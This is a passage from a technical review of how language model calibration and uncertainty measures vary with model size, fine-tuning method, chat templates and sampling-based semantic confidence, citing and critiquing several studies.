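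The three models also come from three developers, and the two larger ones differ by only 2 billion parameters. When Hager and colleagues trained probes with their remedy, which deliberately weakens a copy of the model so that the probe sees more errors, the Brier score no longer rose consistently with size. The trend therefore depends heavily on how one trains the probe and is weak evidence about the effect of size.

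### Internal signals of correctness

In the same experiments, larger models' internal activations did not consistently separate right answers from wrong ones more clearly on MMLU-Pro or GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For the probes in the table, AUROC on MMLU-Pro was 0.741 for Llama, 0.732 for Gemma and 0.683 for Phi-4. On GPQA, it was 0.685, 0.486 and 0.591. The models ranked differently again on ARC-Easy, which resembles the probes' training questions, with AUROCs of 0.824, 0.771 and 0.838.

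GPQA's test set has only 198 questions, so some of this variation is noise. The probes might also do better with harder training questions. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a probe that works on a small model will work better on a larger one. This doesn't contradict the improvement Kadavath and colleagues found in P(True), because P(True) comes from asking the model about a proposed answer and doesn't depend on what a probe learned from easy data.

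### Long generated text

A model can be well calibrated when it predicts one token and still go wrong over a long passage. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this without needing right and wrong answers. They compared a model's entropy on text it generates with its log loss on text written by people:

$$H = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \text{model}}[-\log \hat{p}(Y)], \qquad L = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \text{human}}[-\log \hat{p}(Y)]$$

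Here $\hat{p}(Y)$ is the probability the model gives to the text $Y$. If the two averages are equal, the model has about the right amount of uncertainty when it writes, given its errors on human text. Generated text tends to be incoherent when entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

Cao and colleagues tested four families of mainly base models, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of the generated text kept rising. Models are trained to continue text that people wrote, but when they generate, they continue their own output, including any mistakes, so errors build up.

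They then fitted the relation

$$\text{calibration error} \propto N^{b},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and a more negative $b$ means faster improvement. The last column is calculated from the fitted values.

| Text | Families | Exponent $b$ | Reduction in error from a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and stories | Llama 2, Pythia | About 0 | None |
| Articles and stories | Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | About −0.13 | 26% |
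| Code | Llama 2, Pythia | About −0.2 | 37% |
| Code | Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | About −0.35 | 55% |

For prose, then, size helps slowly or not at all. Cao and colleagues offer an explanation based on rare words. Imagine that a model loses the thread whenever it produces a token that appeared only once in its training data. More data gives the model further examples of that token, but it also brings in new tokens that appear only once. If the frequency of the token with rank $i$ is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of producing one of these tokens after $m$ training tokens falls as

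$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

In the stories, $\alpha$ is about 1.1 and the exponent is −0.10. In code, $\alpha$ is 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, because rare tokens make up less of the total. Both predictions are reasonably close to the measurements. But three datasets aren't enough to confirm the theory, and real models lose coherence for other reasons too.

These findings agree with those of Zhu and colleagues, who also tested Pythia and found low ECE at every size when the model predicted a single token of human text. Cao and colleagues found that entropy is close to log loss at the start of a passage but moves away from it later. We therefore can't use ECE on single tokens, even when it is low, to predict how a model will behave several hundred tokens into its own text.

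### Which results conflict

Most of the disagreement comes from using "uncertainty" and "calibration" to mean different things. Prediction sets get smaller as models get larger, mainly because larger models make fewer errors. In most of the families tested, the option probabilities of base models have become better calibrated with size. Stated confidence has hardly changed with size, and its ECE has improved along with accuracy. Entropy calibration is measured over whole passages, without an answer key. A single family could show all of these trends. For written answers, a model's semantic confidence can be well calibrated at any size.

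The ordinary ECE results from Shen and from Kadavath and colleagues look similar but seem to have different causes. In the base models, ECE had no clear relationship to task difficulty. In the tuned models, it was higher on TruthfulQA than on ARC in nine of eleven cases, which would be expected if stated confidence barely changes with difficulty. An evaluator can check for this by comparing average confidence, as well as ECE, on an easy and a hard dataset.

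The two comparisons at roughly equal accuracy come closest to a real conflict. Zhu and colleagues found that calibration improved with size, while Hager and colleagues found that it got worse. Zhu and colleagues used option probabilities from eight Pythia base models with identical training data, whereas Hager and colleagues used probes on three tuned models from different developers. The Pythia study isolates size much better, but its models were guessing on MMLU, so it doesn't show how size affects calibration when capable models have equal accuracy. Testing that would require several capable models from one family and a way of matching accuracy that doesn't select unusual questions for some of them.

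### Parameters, training and ability

Training can change calibration even when the parameter count stays the same. Zhu and colleagues followed one Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters through its training. On MMLU, its accuracy hardly changed, while its ECE kept falling until the last checkpoint, where it rose, which may be a sign of overfitting. They found a similar trend across model sizes. If a larger model in another family was also trained on more data, its better calibration could come from its size or from the extra data.

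Cao and colleagues face the same problem. The newer model families they compare improve faster with size than the older ones. They suspect this is due to changes in the training data, particularly a late stage of training on cleaner, less varied text. They can't test this because only Pythia's developers have published full training details.

Parameter count is also a poor guide to ability across model families. Falcon-40B has about 22 times as many parameters as Qwen-1.8B, but in Ye and colleagues' results it is less accurate (34.5% against 42.3%) and has slightly larger sets (3.48 against 3.38). Yi-6B has less than a tenth of the parameters of DeepSeek-67B or Llama-2-70B, but it is nearly as accurate and matches their set size with four options.

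For some models, even the parameter count is ambiguous. Mixtral-8x7B is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. It has 46.7 billion parameters but uses 12.9 billion for each. Its accuracy of 73.7% and average set size of 2.03 are much closer to those of Qwen-14B (74.0% and 2.17) than to those of the same developer's Mistral-7B (64.1% and 2.43). A report should give both counts, along with the amount of training data if the developer has published it.

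It also helps to plot each uncertainty measure against accuracy as well as parameter count. If models of all sizes fall near one curve, differences in accuracy are enough to explain the trend. If larger models lie consistently above or below smaller ones at the same accuracy, then accuracy doesn't explain the whole trend, and size or training may explain the rest. Testing several checkpoints of one model can then help separate those two effects without having to train a new model family.

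## Comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 includes two reliability diagrams for part of MMLU, one for the base model and one for the fine-tuned model. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the fine-tuned model's did not. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

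OpenAI did not release the weights of either version, so outsiders couldn't look for the cause. The training could have changed the probabilities, but so could the chat template, the fixed markup that presents a prompt as a turn in a conversation. People normally use such a template when they give questions to a tuned model.

### Separating training from format

When developers release both versions of a model, an evaluator can run three tests on the same questions:

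1. The base model gets a plain prompt, which lists the question and its options and ends with "Answer:".
2. The tuned model gets the same plain prompt.
3. The tuned model gets the question inside its chat template.

Comparing the base model with the fine-tuned model, both without the template, shows the effect of training. Running the fine-tuned model again with the template shows the effect of the template. Ye and colleagues and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues both use this design. It doesn't include a run of the base model with the template, because a base model hasn't learned the markup, so the template's effect is known only for models that developers have trained to expect it.

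The two studies end the prompt differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the question in the user's turn and begin the assistant's turn with "Answer:", so the natural next token is a letter. Ye and colleagues format the whole prompt with the tokenizer's standard template function, which probably leaves "Answer:" in the user's turn. If so, the assistant's turn starts empty, and a chat model may begin it with "Sure" instead of a letter. This may be why the template lowered the accuracy of every Llama-2 model in Ye and colleagues' study but slightly raised average accuracy in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' study.

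### Set sizes before and after tuning

Ye and colleagues compared four families on their five tasks. The table shows how each tuned model differed from its base model on average.

| Models | Accuracy, plain prompt | Set size, plain prompt | Accuracy, template | Set size, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B and 13B | Higher | Larger | Lower | Larger |
| Llama-2 70B | Lower | Larger | Lower | Larger |
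| Yi 6B and 34B | Lower | Larger | Lower | Larger |
| DeepSeek 7B | Higher | Larger | Higher | Larger |
| DeepSeek 67B | Higher | Not larger | Higher | Larger |
| Falcon 7B and 40B | Higher | Larger | Not stated | Larger |

Sets grew in every comparison except one, DeepSeek-67B with the plain prompt. For Llama-2, they grew more with the template than without it.

Lower accuracy is enough to explain the larger sets for Yi and for Llama-2 with the template, so those results are weak evidence about certainty itself. The results are more informative where accuracy and set size rose together, which happened for the two smaller Llama-2 models and Falcon with the plain prompt, DeepSeek-7B with either prompt, and DeepSeek-67B with the template.

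Even there, the averages include APS sets, whose size can change with confidence alone, and they count the two options that are never correct. Developers often train chat models to admit ignorance, so a tuned model might well give "I don't know" more probability. Ye and colleagues report results without the two options only for base models. Separate LAC results with four options would show how much of the growth in set size remains.

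### ECE before and after tuning

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the three tests on MMLU with six pairs of newer models, a smaller and a larger pair from each of three families.

| Model | Accuracy (%): base | Tuned, plain | Tuned, template | ECE: base | Tuned, plain | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 68.8 | 69.1 | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 78.6 | 79.3 | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
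| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 69.8 | 73.0 | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 57.0 | 58.1 | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Mean | 68.1 | 71.8 | 72.9 | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. Training accounts for about five-sixths of the average rise in ECE and the template for the rest. The template raised ECE in all six pairs, by amounts ranging from 0.002 for Qwen3 4B to 0.049 for Llama 3.1 8B. The average Brier score also got worse, rising from 0.153 to 0.217 after tuning and to 0.232 with the template.

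The test may have used only the 285 questions in MMLU's development set, rather than the roughly 14,000 in the full test. Fifteen of the eighteen published accuracies are multiples of 1/285. With 285 questions, each accuracy would have a standard error of nearly three percentage points. Most of the increases in ECE after tuning are still far too large to be noise, but the one for Llama 3.1 70B might be noise, and the template's effects on accuracy and on Qwen3 4B's ECE are too small to show much.

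The Brier scores in the table seem to count only the probability of the top answer, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe counting the probabilities of all four options. For a model with 58% accuracy, the method they describe can't give a Brier score above about 0.32 if the probabilities add up to 1, yet tuned Gemma 3 4B has a score of 0.416 with the template. Counting only the top answer would explain that score, because a model that is right 58% of the time and almost 100% confident would then have a Brier score of about 0.42, the same as its ECE. This doesn't affect comparisons within the table, but comparing its values with another study's would first require checking the code.

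### Larger models after tuning

After tuning, the larger model in each of the three families has a lower ECE than the smaller one, with or without the template. Before tuning, the larger Llama and Qwen models have a lower ECE by less than 0.01, while the larger Gemma model has a higher ECE than the smaller one (0.103 against 0.062).

If these are top-answer scores, accuracy plus ECE again estimates average confidence. With the template, the estimates are 97% for both Qwen3 models, about 100% and 99% for the smaller and larger Gemma 3 models, and 86% and 90% for the Llama models. By these estimates, the larger models are about as confident as the smaller ones, or more so, but are right more often, as Shen found for stated confidence. The results therefore don't show that size protects a model from the harm of tuning.

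### How sets can grow while confidence rises

The same tuned model can be both "more uncertain" when measured by set size and "overconfident" when measured by ECE.

Suppose a base model answers 100 questions with four options each. On 60 easy questions, it gives its top answer a probability of 0.90, splits the rest evenly, and is right 54 times. On 40 hard questions, its probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, and each option is correct as often as its probability implies. The model is perfectly calibrated and has an accuracy of 74%.

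Now suppose that tuning leaves every top answer the same but makes the model more confident. In one version, the model gives its top answer 0.98 on the easy questions, and its probabilities on the hard ones become 0.94, 0.03, 0.015 and 0.015. In another, it gives its top answer 0.97 and each other option 0.01 on every question.

| | Base model | More confident, still separates easy from hard | More confident, treats all questions alike |
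|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mean entropy (0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| LAC set size for 90% coverage | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 |

The set sizes depend on how low LAC must set its probability threshold. In the base model, 74 correct answers have a probability of at least 0.50 and another 12 have 0.30, which makes 86. To cover 90, LAC must accept options with a probability of 0.10. It then includes all four options on the hard questions but only the top one on the easy questions, for an average of 2.2. The second column has different probabilities in the same order, so its sets are the same. In the third, the 26 correct answers that the model missed all have a probability of 0.01, so LAC must include every option to cover 90.

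Entropy falls and expected calibration error (ECE) rises in both versions, but the prediction sets grow only in the version that has lost some ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Calling that version "more uncertain" is misleading, because its entropy is lower than before.

We can only infer whether this happened to the models that Ye and colleagues tested, because they don't report entropy, ECE or AUROC for the chat versions. Reporting AUROC in all three runs would show whether it did.

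Pythia and Dolly, a version of Pythia with additional training on instructions and responses, show the same fall in entropy and rise in ECE outside MMLU. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, asked both models to classify sentences from medical abstracts as describing a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship.

| | Pythia 7B | Dolly 7B | Pythia 12B | Dolly 12B |
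|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.251 | 0.240 | 0.231 | 0.212 |
| Entropy (maximum 1.39) | 1.32 | 0.91 | 1.32 | 0.53 |
| ECE | 0.131 | 0.363 | 0.149 | 0.564 |

All four models scored at or slightly below chance. The Pythia base models spread probability almost evenly across the options, which is appropriate at that accuracy. The fine-tuned Dolly models were no more accurate but much more confident, and the larger one was worse calibrated than the smaller. The study doesn't report prediction set sizes, but a model at chance needs sets averaging about 3.6 of the four options to reach 90% coverage, however confident it is. Pythia and Dolly would therefore look equally uncertain by set size, but Dolly would look far more certain by entropy.

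Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues' most striking example of overconfidence is another model, which was over 95% confident on most questions and right on 33%. They describe it as instruction-tuned but list it as "qwen-7b-base", and they tested no other version of it. The Pythia and Dolly pairs are better evidence about tuning because the models in each pair start from the same weights.

### Answers presented as the model's own

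A chat template also marks which text is the user's and which is the model's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears in the assistant's turn than when it appears in the user's.

To test this, they presented each of the four options for every MMLU question, one at a time, as the answer. The answer appeared in the assistant's turn in one version of the prompt and in the user's message in the other. They measured confidence in three ways: P(True), a stated percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers between 0 and 1. The table gives averages over the six tuned models, with the base models for comparison.

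| Measure of confidence | Extra confidence in "own" answer (points) | ECE: base model | ECE: tuned, own answer | ECE: tuned, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Seven phrases | 26.8 | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

These ECEs are much higher than the earlier ones because the model judges four answers to each question, and three of them are wrong. A model that gave 90% confidence each time would have an ECE of 0.65. Since only one answer is correct, the four confidences for a question should add up to 100%. They added up to between about 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, when the answers were presented as the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's.

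On all three measures, all six models were more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as evidence that it was confident enough to give that answer.

The models had not chosen most of the answers that the prompt attributed to them, so the experiment shows an effect of how the answers were presented, not of whether the models had produced them. For the two stated measures, the wording also differed slightly between the two versions, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other, so the position of the answer may not account for the whole effect.

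The finding leads to a remedy that needs no retraining:

1. Let the model answer the question in the usual way.
2. Start a new conversation, and put both the question and the answer in the user's message.
3. Ask how likely the answer is to be correct, without saying where it came from.

This requires one more call to the model for each answer. With the seven phrases, it brought average ECE below that of the base models. With percentages, it brought average ECE close to that of the base models, and with P(True), it closed about half the gap.

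An evaluator who ignored the model and gave every option a 25% chance would have a Brier score of 0.1875 on this test. Even with the remedy, the tuned models did worse than this on average with P(True) (0.208) and percentages (0.352). They did better only with the seven phrases (0.181), largely because the two Qwen3 models separated right options from wrong ones very well and scored about 0.06.

The remedy seems mainly to lower the stated percentages, since average confidence fell by 0.181 and ECE by almost the same amount, 0.179. When three-quarters of the answers are wrong, almost any reduction in confidence will reduce ECE, so the gain could be smaller on answers that a model would choose itself.

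Other tests suggest that some gain remains. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison without answer options, so the model judged a single answer. Moving the answer to the user's message reduced average ECE by 0.08 to 0.14 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 0.06 to 0.08 on TruthfulQA, and by 0.06 to 0.18 on MMLU questions with the options removed. On the original MMLU questions, it reduced GPT-5.2's ECE by 0.08 to 0.11. The effect was small for some models, including Qwen3 30B on the mathematics problems, so the remedy is worth testing on a sample with known answers before adopting it.

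Asking tuned models for their confidence did not prevent fine-tuning from harming calibration. With the plain prompt, all six tuned models had a higher ECE than their base versions on all three measures. The template had a less consistent effect: with P(True), it lowered the ECE of three tuned models and raised that of the other three.

### Instruction data, LoRA and reinforcement learning

The released models in these comparisons had been through several kinds of training, which the three-run test does not distinguish. Zhu and colleagues separated some of them by tuning the base model LLaMA-7B themselves. As they tuned it, they measured its ECE on MMLU, facts from Wikipedia and ordinary text.

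Zhu and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning on two sets of instructions and responses. Alpaca has 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 seed tasks. Volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant data, from which the researchers took 11,000 single exchanges in English. They cut the two sets to the same size for the comparison and trained for three epochs, or passes through the data.

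Fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration more than fine-tuning on OpenAssistant. On MMLU, the model fine-tuned on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than LLaMA-7B itself after one epoch, possibly because it had become better at following the instructions, but its ECE rose quickly in later epochs. Accuracy stayed fairly stable throughout, so ECE rose mainly because the models became more confident.

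Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how diverse the two datasets are. When they mapped the meanings of the responses, Alpaca's formed dense clusters, while OpenAssistant's were more evenly spread. That is a reasonable guess, but the datasets also differ in authorship and style. A fairer test would vary the diversity of the examples while keeping their source the same.

Calibration also depended on the training method. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, ECE often rose by only about 0.001 during training, while it rose visibly with full fine-tuning. After its first epoch with LoRA, even the model trained on Alpaca was better calibrated on MMLU than LLaMA-7B. The most likely reason is that LoRA keeps the model closer to the base version, whose probabilities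 were better to begin with. A developer who needs a larger change in behavior might not get it from LoRA.

Zhu and colleagues found that RLHF had a small further effect after three epochs of reinforcement learning on the model they had tuned on Alpaca. This result can't support a general claim about RLHF, because they used LoRA for this stage, and LoRA had already limited the harm from supervised tuning. GPT-4, rather than people, also supplied the preference rankings. Finally, the starting model was already badly calibrated, so RLHF had less room to make it worse.

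Studies of DPO, another preference method, suggest the opposite. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found much worse calibration in a DPO version of Mistral-7B than in a version with only supervised tuning. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes a fix applied during training, also found that DPO had the worst calibration of the methods it compared. Because "preference training" is too broad a label, a report should name the algorithm, who or what ranked the answers, and whether all the weights could change.

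### Tuning for a single task

Fine-tuning on general instruction data trains a model to respond to many kinds of request. A model can also be fine-tuned on a single task, with the real outcomes as targets, and this can make its calibration much better. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker et al., 2026) used two sizes of Ministral 3 to predict whether readers of a Luxembourg news site would like or dislike a comment. Each prompt contained 3 to 72 of the reader's earlier reactions, and the model answered with a single token, 1 or 0.

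Both models were trained for one epoch on 57,185 reactions and tested on readers who were not in the training data. The baseline in the table predicts a reader's reactions from the share of comments they liked in the past.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.590 | 0.064 | 0.248 | 0.658 | 0.635 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.491 | 0.165 | 0.281 | 0.663 | 0.648 |
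| Ministral 3 3B, trained on the task | 0.709 | 0.009 | 0.188 | 0.730 | 0.643 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.536 | 0.200 | 0.294 | 0.749 | 0.720 |
| Ministral 3 8B, trained on the task | 0.758 | 0.006 | 0.162 | 0.783 | 0.662 |

Before this training, both models had worse accuracy and ECE than the baseline, and their Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would get. Afterward, their confidence matched their accuracy almost exactly. Discrimination also seems to have improved, since the gap between the larger model's average confidence in right and wrong answers grew from 3 to 12 percentage points.

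Both models were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't compare a base model with a tuned one. It shows that more training can undo overconfidence, at least when the test resembles the training data this closely. The researchers did not test the trained models on other sites or other tasks. Before training, the larger model was more accurate but worse calibrated than the smaller one. In the three families on MMLU, the larger tuned models were better calibrated, so that advantage is not a general rule.

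Results are less predictable when the task requires longer answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning for translation from English to Afrikaans, reading comprehension and mathematics. It combined these three tasks with six models and twelve measures of confidence, for a total of 216 cases. Because a translation can be partly right, the study used the prediction-rejection ratio instead of ECE. To calculate it, the study discarded answers in order of confidence, lowest first, and tracked the average quality of the rest. The ratio is 1 if confidence ranks the answers as well as their true quality would, 0 if it does no better than chance, and negative if it does worse. It therefore measures what this report calls discrimination, although the study calls it calibration.

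After tuning, the score got worse in 112 cases (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant). The study concludes that the direction of change is unpredictable, but its results give a reason to doubt the even split. When average token probability is high, average token entropy is normally low, so the scores for the two measures should improve or worsen together if low entropy is treated as high confidence. In the published results, they change by similar amounts in opposite directions for all 18 combinations of model and task. For BART on reading comprehension, for example, the score rises by 0.626 with token probability and falls by 0.638 with token entropy. This suggests that the study counted high entropy as high confidence, which would turn improvements into losses for that measure, and perhaps for others like it. With token probability alone, the score improved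 in 13 of the 18 combinations, and four of the five declines were in mathematics.

The study's findings about training settings depend less on the direction of the change. The score changed by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next, and the best measure of confidence after the first few epochs was not always the best later. Training on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples gave significantly different scores in 31 of the 216 cases. Some of this difference arose because larger datasets required more training steps, but 13 cases still differed significantly when the number of steps was the same.

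Developers usually choose a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, by its accuracy or loss. Two checkpoints with similar accuracy or loss can differ considerably in how well their confidence ranks their answers. An evaluator with access to several checkpoints should measure ECE and AUROC for each on held-out questions, and repeat the measurement whenever the developer changes the training data or trains for longer. A result for one tuned version of a model does not carry over to the next, even if both started from the same base model.

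## Measuring uncertainty in free-form answers and conversation

Most questions people ask a chat model don't have lettered options. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and it divides its probability among these wordings and many others. A low probability for one wording can mean that the model is unsure of the answer, or only that there are many ways to phrase it.

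Semantic confidence avoids this problem by counting together all wordings that have the same meaning. Evaluators estimate the total by sampling because they can't list every possible wording.

### Semantic confidence from 50 samples

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, used this procedure:

1. Write a prompt with five worked examples in the desired style, followed by the question.
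2. Sample 50 answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged.
3. Reduce each answer to its core, such as "Paris". Simple text rules are enough for numbers. For full sentences, the researchers used a second language model, Qwen3-14B.
4. Group the answers that mean the same thing. For factual questions, the second model judges whether two answers agree, so that "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" end up together.
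5. Take the largest group. Its share of the 50 answers is the semantic confidence, and its meaning counts as the model's answer.
6. Check that answer against the reference answer.
7. Repeat for up to 10,000 questions and calculate the calibration error. The researchers used SmoothECE, a version of ECE that averages over nearby confidence levels instead of sorting answers into bins.

Suppose a model gives these 50 answers when asked for the capital of Australia:

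| Wording | Number of answers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 14 | Sydney |
| "Canberra" | 12 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 10 | Canberra |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | 9 | Canberra |
| "Melbourne" | 5 | Melbourne |

The most common wording is "Sydney", with 14 of the 50 answers (28%), but the most common meaning is Canberra, with 31 (62%). The semantic confidence is therefore 62%, and the model's answer is right. One question can't show whether 62% was the appropriate confidence. The model is calibrated at that level if it is right on about 62 of every 100 questions it answers with 62% confidence.

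The standard error of a 62% share is about 7 percentage points with 50 samples and about 15 with ten. The estimate is also too high when no answer is clearly the most likely. If ten answers are equally likely, each has a true share of 10%, but the largest group among 50 samples will average about 17%.

Grouping mistakes also distort the measured confidence, which falls when the judge model separates two wordings of the same answer and rises when it merges different answers. Evaluators should therefore name the judge model and check a sample of its decisions by hand.

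### When no sample is right

Sampling causes a different problem for conformal prediction. In Ye and colleagues' TriviaQA test, coverage was below the 90% target for all seven models, ranging from 76.5% for Falcon-7B to 88.9% for Qwen-72B. They scored each of the 20 sampled answers by its perplexity, which is higher when its tokens are less probable on average, and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer.

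The coverage guarantee doesn't hold here because the correct answer may be missing from the samples. Mouzouni handles this problem with a flag. Exact matching can also reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

Two other methods from 2026 account for missing answers. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, begin by calculating the lowest error rate that sampling allows. If $F$ of the $n$ calibration questions have no correct answer among their samples, that rate is approximately

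$$\alpha_{\min} = \frac{F+1}{n+1}.$$

The paper leaves out the 1 in the numerator, although its calibration step requires it. With 99 calibration questions, 14 of them without a correct sample, the lowest rate is 15%, so no way of choosing among the samples can guarantee more than 85% coverage.

If the evaluator's permitted error rate is above this minimum, the method scores each sampled answer for reliability. It then chooses the strictest cutoff at which the number of calibration questions with no correct answer in their set, plus 1, is at most the permitted error rate times $n+1$.

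Li and colleagues tested this on six datasets, including medical and financial questions, with five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They drew 20 samples per question and averaged the results over 100 random splits. Coverage usually missed the target when the permitted error rate was below the minimum and met it when the rate was higher. Changing the reliability score affected set size much more than coverage.

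Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, separate the two ways in which a set can miss:

$$P(\text{miss}) = P(\text{no correct sample}) + P(\text{all correct samples removed} \mid \text{at least one}) \times P(\text{at least one}).$$

The table shows the first term for two sizes of Llama 3.1 on TriviaQA. An answer counted as correct if it and the reference answer implied each other.

| Parameters | No correct answer in 5 samples (%) | In 10 | In 15 | In 20 |
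|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 17.8 | 13.8 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| 70B | 6.9 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

Quadrupling the number of samples removed only about 40% of the smaller model's failures, and 90% coverage was still not achievable. The larger model did better with five samples than the smaller one did with 20.

The definition of a correct answer had an even greater effect. Hu and colleagues also judged answers by a similarity score between 0 and 1. With 20 samples from the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.4% of questions had no correct sample when the required similarity was 0.5, compared with 7.6% when it was 0.7. Coverage therefore means little unless a report also states how it defines a correct answer.

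To control the second term, Hu and colleagues score the reference answer to every calibration question, even if the model never produced it. This avoids dropping questions from the calibration set, a practice Wang and colleagues criticized. But it requires the extra assumption that when a test question has a correct sample, the score of its best correct sample behaves like the scores of the reference answers. Random shuffling doesn't guarantee this, because the reference answers include some that the model failed to produce.

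In tests with eight models, the error rates stayed within the calculated limits. But the total limit includes both kinds of miss. For the smaller Llama model with five samples, allowing 10% for removed answers gives a total limit of about 28%. That makes the whole set far less reliable than the 90% quoted for its second stage.

### Why calibration can come from predicting text

Nakkiran and colleagues explain how pretraining can produce calibrated semantic confidence, even though developers don't train base models for it. They start from the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the actual text.

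Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where it has 70% semantic confidence. It could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of every wording of its leading answer to each of these questions and raising the probability of all other responses to keep the total at 1. This adjustment depends only on the confidence level, not on which answer is right.

Their theorem covers all adjustments of this kind, with a separate increase or decrease at each confidence level. For any rule for grouping answers, **a model's semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no such adjustment would lower its average loss on them**.

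A short calculation shows why. Let $c$ be the confidence on a group of questions and $a$ the share on which the leading answer is right. Multiply the probability of every wording of the leading answer by $e^t$ and rescale. The average loss changes by

$$\Delta(t) = \log(1 - c + c\,e^t) - a\,t.$$

The slope of this function at $t = 0$ is $c - a$. If the model is overconfident, the slope is positive, so a slightly negative $t$ lowers the loss. If the model is underconfident, the slope is negative, so a slightly positive $t$ lowers the loss. If confidence equals accuracy, the slope is zero, and because the function curves upward everywhere, no value of $t$ lowers the loss.

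For a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60, the best multiplier is about 0.64. It brings the confidence down to 0.60 and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question, using natural logarithms.

The theorem doesn't show that real models are calibrated. That requires two more steps, and neither has a full proof.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Perfect calibration is equivalent to having no adjustment of this kind that lowers the loss. | Proved |
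| Pretraining leaves no loss-lowering adjustment that the model could easily have learned. | Conjectured, with a proof of a weaker statement |
| The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers. | Conjectured, with a proof that the adjustment is easy to compute from such predictions |

The last step is necessary because a model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as its final answer, it has to change the probabilities of its first token, before it has settled on a wording. Let $g$ be the chance that the answer will end up in the leading group if the model continues with a particular token. The adjusted probability of that token is proportional to

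$$p(\text{token}) \times (1 - g + g\,e^t).$$

This is a small calculation if the values of $g$ are available. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a formal version of this claim, but they don't prove that a model will learn the calculation during training.

The condition requires the model to predict its own answers, not the correct answer. If a model would answer "Sydney" 60% of the time when asked for the capital of Australia, it must be able to predict that 60% from the question alone, but it doesn't have to contain the information that the capital is Canberra.

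The account also requires the questions to resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest base models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA, but they measured calibration from option probabilities on multiple-choice questions.

### Tests on direct answers and reasoning

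The theory predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly. It doesn't apply to models tuned with preferences or rewards, because those methods don't minimize the same loss. It also doesn't apply to models that reason step by step before answering, because a model usually can't predict its final answer to a hard math problem until it has worked through the steps.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations with base and tuned models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama. They used two mathematical datasets (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). They prompted the models for a short answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning.

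| Model and style of answer | Calibration of semantic confidence |
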